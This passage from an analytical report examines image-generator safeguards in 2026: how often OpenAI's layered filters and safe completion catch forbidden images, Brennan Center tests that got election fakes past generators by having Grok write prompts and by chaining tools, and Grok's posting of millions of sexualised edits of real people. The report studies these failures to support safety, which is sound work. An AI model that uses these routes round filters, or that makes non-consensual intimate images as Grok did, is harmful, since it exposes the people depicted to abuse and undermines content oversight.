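ROOST notes that precision on a fixed test set can be very different from precision in live use, where abusive images are much rarer. The table shows a hypothetical classifier with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate, screening a million images each time.

| Share of images that are abusive | Abusive images | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
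| 1 in 2 | 500,000 | 450,000 | 500 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 990 | 90.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |

In the last row, 11 of every 12 flags are wrong. A 48% cut in flags with no loss of recall would reduce the total from 1,090 to about 567. Ninety of the flagged images would be abusive, a precision of 16%. To match the 72% that fal reported without losing recall, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless image in 29,000. A stricter threshold is an easier way to raise precision, but it lowers recall.

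### Why people still review the flags

A platform that acted on every flag in the last row would wrongly accuse about 1,000 people for every 90 abusive images it found. Those people can lose their accounts and be reported to the authorities, perhaps over a family photograph or a picture taken for a doctor. False reports also take time from investigators who are trying to find children. OpenAI says that a score alone cannot establish abuse and that people with the relevant expertise must review flagged images.

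This work can harm reviewers' mental health. Rodriguez and colleagues say one benefit of classifiers is that they protect reviewers from large amounts of traumatic material. The 48% cut offers less of this protection than it appears to, because nearly all the images it removes from the queue are harmless. Reviewers save time but still see about the same number of abusive images.

Human review also corrects only false alarms, because reviewers never see the abusive images that the classifier fails to flag. In the last row of the table, 10 such images remain among almost 999,000 unflagged ones, so a reviewer would have to check about 100,000 images to find one. This makes recall very hard to measure in live use, so platforms have to rely on tests with known abuse images, such as the one in which OpenAI's classifier missed almost four in ten images of Black children.

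## ChatGPT Images: how much each layer of filtering catches

LlavaGuard and OpenAI's CSAM classifier are single filters that other companies can add to their services. OpenAI runs several filters around its own image generator in ChatGPT, hoping that each will catch some of what the others miss. The system cards it published in 2026 contain enough figures to check how well this works.

### The order of the checks

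Safety classifiers first check each image request to ChatGPT Images 2.0 (April 2026). If they flag the request as breaking OpenAI's policies, ChatGPT refuses it before it reaches the image generator. OpenAI calls this an upstream refusal.

If the request passes, a monitor checks all the text and pictures before they reach the generator, including any photograph the user has uploaded. The monitor is a multimodal model that OpenAI trained to reason about its content policies, so it resembles a guard model such as LlavaGuard more than it resembles DALL·E 3's output classifier. If the monitor finds a violation, it blocks generation. Otherwise the generator makes the picture, and the monitor checks the result before the user sees it.

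In Images 2.5, released in September 2026, OpenAI added an analysis of the uploaded picture and the prompt together to look for malicious edits. The prompt "remove the clothes" is harmless with a photograph of a washing line but harmful with one of a colleague, so a filter that assessed the prompt and picture separately could pass both.

### Two layers tested on the same images

For the April card, OpenAI wrote prompts intended to produce forbidden images in every category it tracks, such as violence and sexual content. In instant mode, which generates an image immediately, these prompts produced 3,112 images. OpenAI used the consensus of 10 judgements from a grading model to decide whether each image broke policy, and counted 685 (22.0%) as violations.

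OpenAI then checked which of the 685 images each layer would have caught by itself. Normally, a refused request never produces a picture, so for this test the generator had to run even when the prompt layer refused. The image layer, which assesses the picture, caught 598 (87.3%), and the prompt layer, which assesses the request, caught 529 (77.2%). At least one layer caught 658 (96.1%), and users would have seen the remaining 27.

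OpenAI's totals are enough to work out how the two layers overlapped:

| | Prompt layer caught | Prompt layer missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image layer caught | 469 | 129 | 598 |
| Image layer missed | 60 | 27 | 87 |
| Total | 529 | 156 | 685 |

The image layer also caught 469 of the 529 cases that the prompt layer caught. Even so, users would have seen 87 forbidden images instead of 27 without the prompt layer, and 156 without the image layer.

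If the layers made their errors independently, the share of images that both missed would be the product of their separate miss rates:

12.7% × 22.8% = 2.9%

That would be about 20 images. The actual share was 3.9%, because the prompt layer did worse on the images that the image layer had missed. It missed 31% of those (27 of 87), compared with 22% of the images that the image layer had caught (129 of 598). Multiplying the image layer's miss rate by this higher figure gives the right answer:

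12.7% × 31.0% = 3.9%

Some requests are probably hard for both layers. If a picture breaks policy only because of an obscure symbol, the wording of the request and the picture may both look innocent. The same company also wrote the policies for both layers, so a gap in the policy would affect both. But the link between their errors is weak. Chance alone would produce one at least this strong about one time in 20, so the test is too small to firmly establish it.

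A developer who multiplied the two miss rates would have underestimated the number of forbidden images shown by about a quarter. The error would be much larger if the two layers missed more of the same images. In the worst case, the prompt layer would catch none of the 87 images that the image layer missed, and all 87 would be shown.

### Safe completion in thinking mode

Images 2.0 also has a thinking mode, which reasons about a request before drawing. It can search the web and make several images from one prompt. OpenAI trained it to respond to a harmful request with a safe version of the picture, a technique the company calls safe completion. For example, if a user asks for a gory battle scene, a model trained this way might draw the battle without the wounds.

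The first run in thinking mode produced so few forbidden images that OpenAI repeated the prompts until it had enough to measure the filters' recall. The table compares the two modes. The rows for independent errors and for forbidden images shown are calculated from OpenAI's counts.

| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Broke policy | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
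| Caught by the image layer | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Caught by the prompt layer | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Caught by at least one layer | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both, if errors were independent | 2.9% | 12.0% |
| Missed by both, actual | 3.9% | 12.5% |
| Forbidden images shown, out of all generated | 0.87% | 0.84% |

Thinking mode produced less than a third as many forbidden images per prompt as instant mode, but users would have seen nearly the same number. For every 1,000 images generated, instant mode made 220 that broke policy, and the filters caught 211 of them. Thinking mode made 67, and the filters caught 58. Between 8 and 9 got through in both modes. Almost all the forbidden images that safe completion prevented were therefore ones the filters would have stopped anyway. If the filters had caught the same share in thinking mode as in instant mode, only about 3 in 1,000 would have got through.

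Recall dropped because each layer did worse on its own. The drop didn't come from both layers missing the same requests, since their errors in thinking mode were close to independent. The layers did worse most likely because the model had already detected the obvious requests and made them safe, leaving the filters with the subtle ones. The prompt layer's larger drop is consistent with this, since both the model and a text filter can easily detect a request that states its purpose openly.

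Some of the remaining images may also have been borderline. If the model removes most but not all of the harm from an image, the filters may let it pass while the grader still fails it. The images missed in thinking mode would then be milder than those missed in instant mode. OpenAI's figures can't show this because they record only whether an image broke policy, not how badly.

XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* found a similar difference between two other image generators. Google's Nano Banana Pro modifies prompts to make the pictures safer, while Seedream 4.5 relies on blocking. When a harmful request gets past Seedream's filters, the result tends to be highly toxic or disturbing. Nano Banana Pro gave safe results 52% of the time and Seedream 40%. Those rates come from a different set of prompts and a different judge, so they can't be used to compare either model with ChatGPT.

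Safe completion still has advantages that the final rate doesn't measure. Users whose request was clumsy rather than malicious get a picture they may be able to use. The model also remains fairly safe if a filter fails, since only 6.7% of its images broke policy before any filtering. However, safe completion may also tone down harmless requests, and a count of refusals would not include users who got a blander picture than they asked for.

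### Images 2.5: a small improvement that could be chance

Images 2.5 consists of two models, Sunburst and Flare. For the system card of 8 September 2026, OpenAI tested both, and retested Images 2.0 for comparison, on prompts designed to produce forbidden images.

| System | Safe image generated | Blocked | Unsafe image shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.0 | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% |
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
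| Images 2.5 Flare | 79.4% | 19.2% | 1.41% |

The card doesn't give the number of prompts, but the percentages are consistent with a set of 3,112, the number of images in April's instant-mode test. That would mean 51 unsafe images for Images 2.0, 34 for Sunburst and 44 for Flare.

OpenAI compared the systems with McNemar's test, which suits experiments where two systems receive the same prompts. The test counts only the prompts on which one system succeeded and the other failed, and compares the split between the systems with what coin tosses would produce. Suppose that two systems gave different results on 10 prompts and the newer one was safer on 7. Coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven 34% of the time, so the result would not show that the newer system is safer. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if this probability is below 5%, which here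 would require the newer system to be safer on at least 9 of the 10 prompts.

Neither new model differed significantly from Images 2.0 in the share of unsafe images shown. This doesn't prove that they are equally safe, because failures are so rare that a test would need roughly 7,000 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop from 1.64% to 1.09%. The rise in safe images generated was significant for both models, so the generators themselves seem to have become safer.

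The gap between the two tests of Images 2.0 is larger than the gap between it and either new model. In April, 0.87% of its instant-mode images were forbidden images that got past the filters. In September the figure was 1.64%, and chance is unlikely to account for the whole rise. OpenAI does not explain the rise, but the prompts, the grader or the filters could have changed between the tests. Comparing Sunburst's 1.09% from the September test with Images 2.0's 0.87% from April would make Sunburst look less safe, although Sunburst had the lower rate when OpenAI tested them together.

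### Blocking sexual images, redrawing hateful ones

Unlike the April card, the September card also divides the results by type of harm. The table gives five of the nine categories for Sunburst. The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of unsafe results that the filters stopped, assuming that every blocked request would have led to an unsafe picture.

| Category | Safe image generated | Blocked | Unsafe image shown | Share stopped by the filters |
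|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 99% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 97% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 96% |
| Political content | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 96% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 78% |

Sexual and hateful prompts produced unsafe pictures at similarly low rates, but for different reasons. The filters blocked nine in ten of the sexual prompts, whereas nearly nine in ten of the hateful prompts produced a harmless picture. A generator can often leave out a slur or a symbol and still draw the rest of the scene, but a request for an explicit picture leaves nothing harmless to draw, so the system can do little except refuse.

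Protection against sexual images therefore depends heavily on the filters. If they all stopped working, up to 90% of the sexual prompts in this test could produce a forbidden picture, compared with 12% of the hateful ones. The true figure for sexual prompts may be lower. OpenAI reports requests refused before generation together with finished pictures that the monitor blocked, and some of the refused requests might have produced nothing explicit, especially if OpenAI has removed sexual pictures from the training data.

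The filters were weakest on wrongdoing, where they stopped only about four in five unsafe results. Both new models showed slightly more unsafe images in this category than Images 2.0 did (2.86% and 3.27%, against 2.45%). OpenAI notes that such differences are not significant, and they may amount to only one or two images, since the percentages would fit 7, 8 and 6 failures on 245 prompts. For extremism, the percentages would fit 39 prompts, so the apparent improvement from 2.56% to zero could reflect a single image.

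### Diagrams that could help someone make a weapon

In 2023, OpenAI's testers judged the risk from DALL·E 3's weapons diagrams to be minimal, partly because the science in them was wrong. Images 2.0 is much better at detailed diagrams and legible text, so OpenAI tested it with prompts for pictures, such as infographics, that could help a novice make biotoxins and other dangerous substances. A bioweapons expert found that a limited number of the results were accurate enough to potentially help.

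OpenAI responded by applying the precautions it uses for language models with high capability in biology. It wrote a version of its biological safety policy for images, and the monitor applies that policy to everything that enters or leaves the generator. On a test set of 772 images in this risk category, the monitor's recall and precision were comparable to those of OpenAI's text filters, but the card does not give either figure. Automated systems and human reviewers also examine conversations afterwards for signs of biological misuse, which can catch someone whose individual requests all looked acceptable. OpenAI suspends some accounts that show a continuing pattern.

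OpenAI tested Images 2.5 by giving the generator questions from its language model tests and having it write its reasoning and final answer inside a picture. Neither Sunburst nor Flare reached the threshold for high capability in biology. This method measures what a model knows, while the expert in April judged whether a picture would be useful to a novice, so the result does not overturn the earlier finding. OpenAI kept the precautions in place.

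### The limits of a company's own test

OpenAI wrote the prompts, built the filters and ran the grader. Its prompts can cover only the kinds of attack its staff have thought of. Outside testers, including the British company Mindgard, still obtained banned images in 2026. B2B News' *ChatGPT safeguards questioned after violent image test* (2026) reported Mindgard's findings in June, along with OpenAI's statement that it had acted on them.

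An error by the grader would also be hard to notice. In the April test, the grader passed 2,427 of the instant-mode images. If 1% of those broke policy and the filters missed them too, the number of forbidden images shown would rise from 27 to 51. Grading each image ten times reduces random errors but not consistent ones, since a model that misclassifies a symbol once will probably do so every time. The monitor might well make the same mistake, because it is also a model that checks images against OpenAI's policies. OpenAI acknowledges that the automated labels may contain errors, but neither card reports a sample graded by people, which would show how often they occur.

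Neither card gives an over-refusal rate. In April, OpenAI counted a result as safe if the grader approved the image or a filter caught it, so the published figures would be the same even if the filters had also blocked many of the 2,427 acceptable images. OpenAI published over-refusal figures for DALL·E 3 and 4o image generation. Without them for the 2026 systems, nobody outside the company can tell whether OpenAI reached its 99% by building better filters or by setting stricter thresholds.

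Letting unsafe images through and blocking harmless ones both matter more as use grows. People made more than 3 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools in September, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), and 4 billion by November. The share of requests as hard as those in the tests is unknown. If it were one in 10,000, Sunburst's rate of 1.09% would mean about 4,400 unsafe images a week. If the filters wrongly blocked 1% of all other requests, they would stop about 40 million harmless images a week.

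The September results apply only to the models and filters OpenAI tested, which it has already replaced. It released Images 2.6 on 4 November, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety* lists a separate system card for it. The new version also makes GIFs, so output checks have to cover a sequence of frames instead of a single picture.

### The Brennan Center's election tests

Outsiders can't inspect ChatGPT's filters, but they can give the same prompts to several companies' products and repeat the test later. The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, did this with false claims about US elections.

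Its study ran from February to August 2026. Lawrence Norden, a co-author, described the method to Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*. The team chose myths that recur every election, such as rigged voting machines and fake ballots that appear after the polls close, and asked chatbots to write 100 prompts, usable with any image tool, for fake evidence of them. Most of the chatbots refused. Grok, which has weaker limits, wrote the prompts, and the team gave them to the image generators.

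All six generators produced fake election material, according to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026). The results included a person stuffing a stack of mail ballots into a drop box and a government memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. In text, by contrast, six chatbots had disputed every election conspiracy theory the team put to them, even under pressure.

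The team repeated the image test in October, shortly before the midterm elections. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports that only one company had made real improvements, and *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) identifies that company as OpenAI.

| Generator | Spring 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Occasionally made realistic fakes | Consistently drew cartoons instead |
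| Gemini | Put a visible watermark on its pictures | Made more realistic pictures with only an invisible watermark |
| Meta AI | Refused to make a fake executive order on mail voting | Made it, with some garbled text |
| The other three | Made fakes | Changed little |

ChatGPT's cartoons are a form of safe completion. They can still illustrate a false claim, but nobody will mistake one for a photograph of a crime. The Brennan Center's result agrees with OpenAI's figures, in which nine in ten political prompts ended in a safe picture. It also suggests a clearer improvement than those figures do. OpenAI's drop in unsafe political images, from 1.06% to 0.35%, could be a change from 3 pictures to 1 in a set of 282. OpenAI released Images 2.5 between the Brennan Center's two rounds, but the test can't separate the effect of the new model from that of any change to the filters.

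In the spring, ChatGPT's two modes treated the same request differently. The slower one would make a fake Homeland Security memo only with a label marking it as fictional, and the faster one would remove the label. By October, the faster mode drew a cartoon of the memo and the slower one refused. OpenAI's April figures show nearly equal failure rates for the two modes, but they would not have revealed such a gap, because two modes can fail equally often on different requests. A user who can switch between modes can get past the safeguards if either one fails.

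Ahmed also found a weakness in safe completion. When the team asked for a picture of someone tampering with mail ballots, Runway, another generator, drew the scene with ordinary mail, and a different company's tool then added the ballots. Ahmed concludes that refusing outright may sometimes be better. A refusal would deny the user a nearly finished fake, but it would not have helped much here, because the other companies' generators would also make election fakes from scratch.

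Meta AI's change on a single document in the October results may not reflect a change in its safeguards, because a generator can respond differently to the same prompt on two attempts. ChatGPT's shift to cartoons is more convincing evidence because it was consistent. As EconoTimes points out, the research doesn't measure how many voters saw such pictures or whether anyone's vote changed.

If a fake reaches the public, viewers have to recognise it. OpenAI attaches metadata to its pictures recording their origin, using an industry standard called C2PA. Images 2.5 also adds SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind. But when the Brennan Center's team asked chatbots whether the fakes were authentic, most got it wrong, even with pictures they had made themselves. A California law that took effect in August requires companies to label generated images in this way and offer free detection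 tools, but the chatbots failed again when the team tested them afterwards. Norden told Hendrix that one company's mark does not have to be readable by another company's tool, so someone with a suspicious picture may have to guess which generator made it before checking it.

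## Grok: a release with weak limits on editing photographs of people

OpenAI tests its filters on prompts written in-house, and outsiders see few of the results. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), publishes many of its pictures on the social network X, which the same group owns. When users began at the end of 2025 to ask Grok to undress women and children in photographs, outsiders could count the results and see how they changed after each new restriction.

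### What Grok allowed

Any X user could reply to a stranger's post and ask Grok's account to alter the photograph in it, and Grok would post the edited picture publicly. 404 Media reported requests to remove women's clothes as early as May 2025. In August, xAI added a "Spicy Mode" for adult content, including full nudity, to Grok's own website, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European non-profit AI Forensics. The Independent reports that X introduced a feature for altering real photographs on 29 December. Two days later, Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini.

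On X, Grok typically refused to make nude images but would put people in revealing clothes when asked, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. This restricted how much of the body a picture showed, regardless of whether the person had consented.

AI Forensics notes that xAI had signed the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI, which commits it to identifying risks from CSAM and non-consensual intimate images. X's risk reports to the EU described labels for synthetic media, detection of posts that break its rules, and hash matching, which cannot recognise a picture that Grok has just made.

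Vergnolle (2026) points out in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok. One rated the spread of CSAM a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

### How many pictures

*Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times analysis, used data from a company that collects posts on X. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's bikini picture and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, a fourteenfold rise.

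AI Forensics, the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, each estimated how many of Grok's images were sexualised. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) presents AI Forensics' initial findings.

| | AI Forensics | New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates of the images examined | 25 December to 1 January | 1 to 7 January | 29 December to 8 January |
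| Images examined | 20,000 | 525,000 | 20,000 |
| What counted | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis | Sexualised images of women | Photorealistic people in sexual poses, underwear or swimwear |
| Share that counted | 53% | 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | None | 1.8 million in nine days | 3.0 million in 11 days |

According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, 12,995 of the 20,000 images in CCDH's random sample counted as sexualised. The 95% margin of sampling error is about 0.7 percentage points either way, or some 30,000 images in the total of 3 million.

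The classifier is a larger source of error. CCDH reported an F1 score of 95% for its AI-assisted method. The true total would be about 2.7 million if all the errors behind that score were false alarms, and about 3.3 million if they were all misses. A CCDH spokesperson told South West Londoner that people had reviewed the sample, but CCDH labels the counts as AI-assisted in its table.

The New York Times used one model to find women and another to decide whether the image was sexual, and people then checked a selection. The second model was presumably OpenAI's moderation service, which the article links to. That service caught only 45% of unsafe pictures in LlavaGuard's tests, so the estimate of 1.8 million may well be too low. AI Forensics used a small version of Google's Gemini and checked 100 images by hand. Its 20,000 images were not a random sample and were requested by about 8,500 users,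 so an ordinary margin of error would be misleading.

None of these totals is a count of non-consensual edits. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains that CCDH did not examine the prompts, so its figure includes invented people. It also includes anyone who asked for a swimwear picture of themselves. But Bouchaud found that 97.5% of replies mentioning Grok came from someone other than the original poster, which suggests that many of the edits were of other people's photographs.

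The number of images of children is much less certain. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of likely children in its sample and estimated a total of about 23,000. Sampling error gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, before counting mistakes about age. Bouchaud found 30 images of young or very young women and girls in minimal attire among 20,000, a rate that would give about 7,000 over the same period. The two counts covered different days and used different definitions, but the gap shows how much the result depends on who judges a generated person's age.

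X and xAI did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment on the estimates. Musk said on 14 January that he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images made by Grok. CCDH's figure includes children in swimwear, so his statement does not contradict it. But AI Forensics reported sexual material from Grok's website that appeared to show minors, and flagged it to French regulators.

### Limiting the feature to subscribers

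On 8 or 9 January (sources differ, perhaps because of time zones), X began allowing only paying users to request images from Grok's account. AI Forensics found that verified users had made 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. Conger and colleagues report that volume dropped significantly but give no figure. If existing subscribers had kept making images at the same rate and nobody else had subscribed, output would have fallen from about 490,000 images a day to 108,000, still three times the rate before the surge.

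This restriction reduces the number of people who can make requests but does not screen the requests. X told Campaign Asia that paying users could not edit people into revealing clothing either, but it did not announce a technical block on such edits until the following week. Free users could still alter photographs with X's "Edit image" feature and on Grok's separate website and app, where xAI did not limit image generation to subscribers until March.

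### Blocking edits of real people

Late on 14 January, X announced in a statement quoted by DW that it had stopped Grok's account from editing "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". The block also applied to subscribers.

Only AI Forensics measured Grok's output both before and after a restriction. People in minimal attire appeared in about half of Grok's images between 25 December and 1 January, and in fewer than 10% on 13 and 14 January. Most of this drop came before X announced the block. xAI may have switched on a filter early, but the subscriber limit had also changed who was making requests, and the trend may have been fading, so the cause of the drop can't be determined from these figures.

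On 15 January, after the announcement, The Washington Times (2026) noted multiple reports that the block was not yet working. A week later, Conger and colleagues found that Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The filter therefore seems to have blocked particular garments more reliably than sexualised edits in general.

The block also left out Grok's website and app. AI Forensics analysed about 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. The brief doesn't explain how AI Forensics chose the conversations, so they show what Grok could produce but not how often. In June, Wired reported that Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women.

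### Blocking by country

In the same statement, X said it would block the generation of pictures of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothes wherever such pictures are illegal. Campaign Asia reported that this block would cover every Grok product, including the app. The Associated Press's *X says Grok, Musk's AI chatbot, is blocked from undressing images* (2026) describes the same plan.

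None of the three groups measured the effect of this block separately. The block depends on where the user is, so it doesn't protect a woman in a country that bans such pictures from a user in a country that allows them. If that user posts the pictures on X, they can still reach her friends and colleagues.

### Weak filters or wide distribution

It is hard to tell how much of the surge was due to weak safeguards, because distribution changed at the same time. Grok had made similar edits since at least May, but at the end of December X made editing easier and X's owner advertised it. Other users could also see from each public result what they could ask for. None of the three studies covers only the days before the surge, so they cannot show whether the share of sexualised pictures rose along with the total.

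Tools for making such images already existed. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest sites for fake sexual videos of real people, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, according to Conger and colleagues. Grok posted far more images in days, though videos and single pictures are not directly comparable. CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, attributes the difference to distribution, ease of use and integration into a large platform.

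Even without a classifier, X could have reduced the public humiliation by sending edited pictures only to the person who requested them. People could still have made the pictures, just as they made more explicit material on Grok's website.

The case is better evidence that a basic input filter would have helped. AI Forensics found that users got these pictures with simple, direct requests and did not have to circumvent anything. They were open about their purpose, unlike people who design prompts to defeat OpenAI's layered filters. By 22 January, Grok was ignoring most requests for bikinis, so xAI could probably have built at least that protection before the surge.

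### Who is responsible

xAI at first answered journalists' questions with the words "legacy media lies". Musk wrote on 3 January that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would suffer the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. X says it has zero tolerance for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity, and xAI's terms make users responsible for what they generate.

Critics reply that xAI could foresee the misuse and had the means to prevent it. Vergnolle argues that the company removed its guardrails, or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. Indicator cites a CNN report that, shortly before the surge, Musk had complained at a meeting about restrictions on Grok's image generation. AI Forensics accuses X of making money from the capability by limiting it to subscribers instead of removing it.

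Users who request illegal pictures are to blame, but so is the company, because Grok made the pictures and posted them from its own account. Punishing users also comes too late for the victim. SWGfL, a British online safety charity, objects that X protected people only after the abuse had happened. According to Engadget, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still on X on 15 January, and even after X removed a post, the picture remained available at its direct address.

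### Investigations and lawsuits

Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok in January. All three restored access by 1 February, Malaysia after X added safeguards and the Philippines after xAI promised to remove certain tools. Most investigations in other countries have taken much longer.

| Authority | Subject | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, the UK communications regulator | X's duties to protect users from illegal content | Investigation open, with no provisional finding as of 14 October |
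| European Commission | X's management of the risks from Grok | Investigation still pending on 3 December |
| Paris prosecutors | Sexual deepfakes, among other matters | Searched X's offices in February; Musk missed a hearing in April |
| Irish Data Protection Commission | Use of personal data | Opened an investigation in February |
| Canada's Privacy Commissioner | Use of personal data | Found in June that Grok had broken privacy law |
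| California's attorney general | Possible breaches of state law by xAI | Announced an investigation in January |

Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) at first also covered the protection of children from pornography. Ofcom found that some accounts without age checks could see restricted pornography, and set that part aside after X fixed the fault. If Ofcom finds that X broke the duties still under investigation, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

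Ofcom's investigation does not include xAI, according to MLex's *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law*. The European Commission is investigating X under the EU's Digital Services Act, which did not cover Grok's separate website and app when AI Forensics examined the rules in January. The block on editing real people did not apply to that website and app, so pressure on X alone could fail to stop the most explicit uses.

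In January, 35 US state attorneys general called on xAI to stop Grok from generating sexual deepfakes. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI over sexualised pictures of her. In March, three teenagers from Tennessee sued over abuse images that a Grok user had made from pictures of them, and the city of Baltimore sued under consumer protection law. Vergnolle also cites claims that xAI trained its model on CSAM and did not use "industry-standard guardrails". These are allegations rather than court findings.

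### New duties to prevent the pictures

In September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. The duty to introduce these measures concerns what platforms distribute. The UK's planned exception for CSAM testing would permit tests of generators without requiring them.

The EU now regulates the generator itself through a ban on "nudification" systems, which took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Kitson (2026) explains in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that providers may not put a system on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards against making non-consensual intimate material or CSAM. Examples include safe prompt design and abuse detection. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide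 turnover.

The EU ban may not cover most of the pictures counted in January. *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026) describes it as applying to realistic depictions, without explicit consent, of an identifiable person's intimate parts or of that person in sexually explicit activity. An edit that puts a clothed woman in a bikini might fall outside that definition. AI Forensics argued in January that laws limited to explicit images miss such harm, and Canadian legislators amended a criminal bill in the spring to include "nearly nude" pictures.

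Vergnolle questions whether the EU needed another rule when it had not yet enforced the existing ones against X. The new ban fills a gap by requiring safeguards in the generator, but it too depends on enforcement. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December, the day after the ban took effect, that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU.
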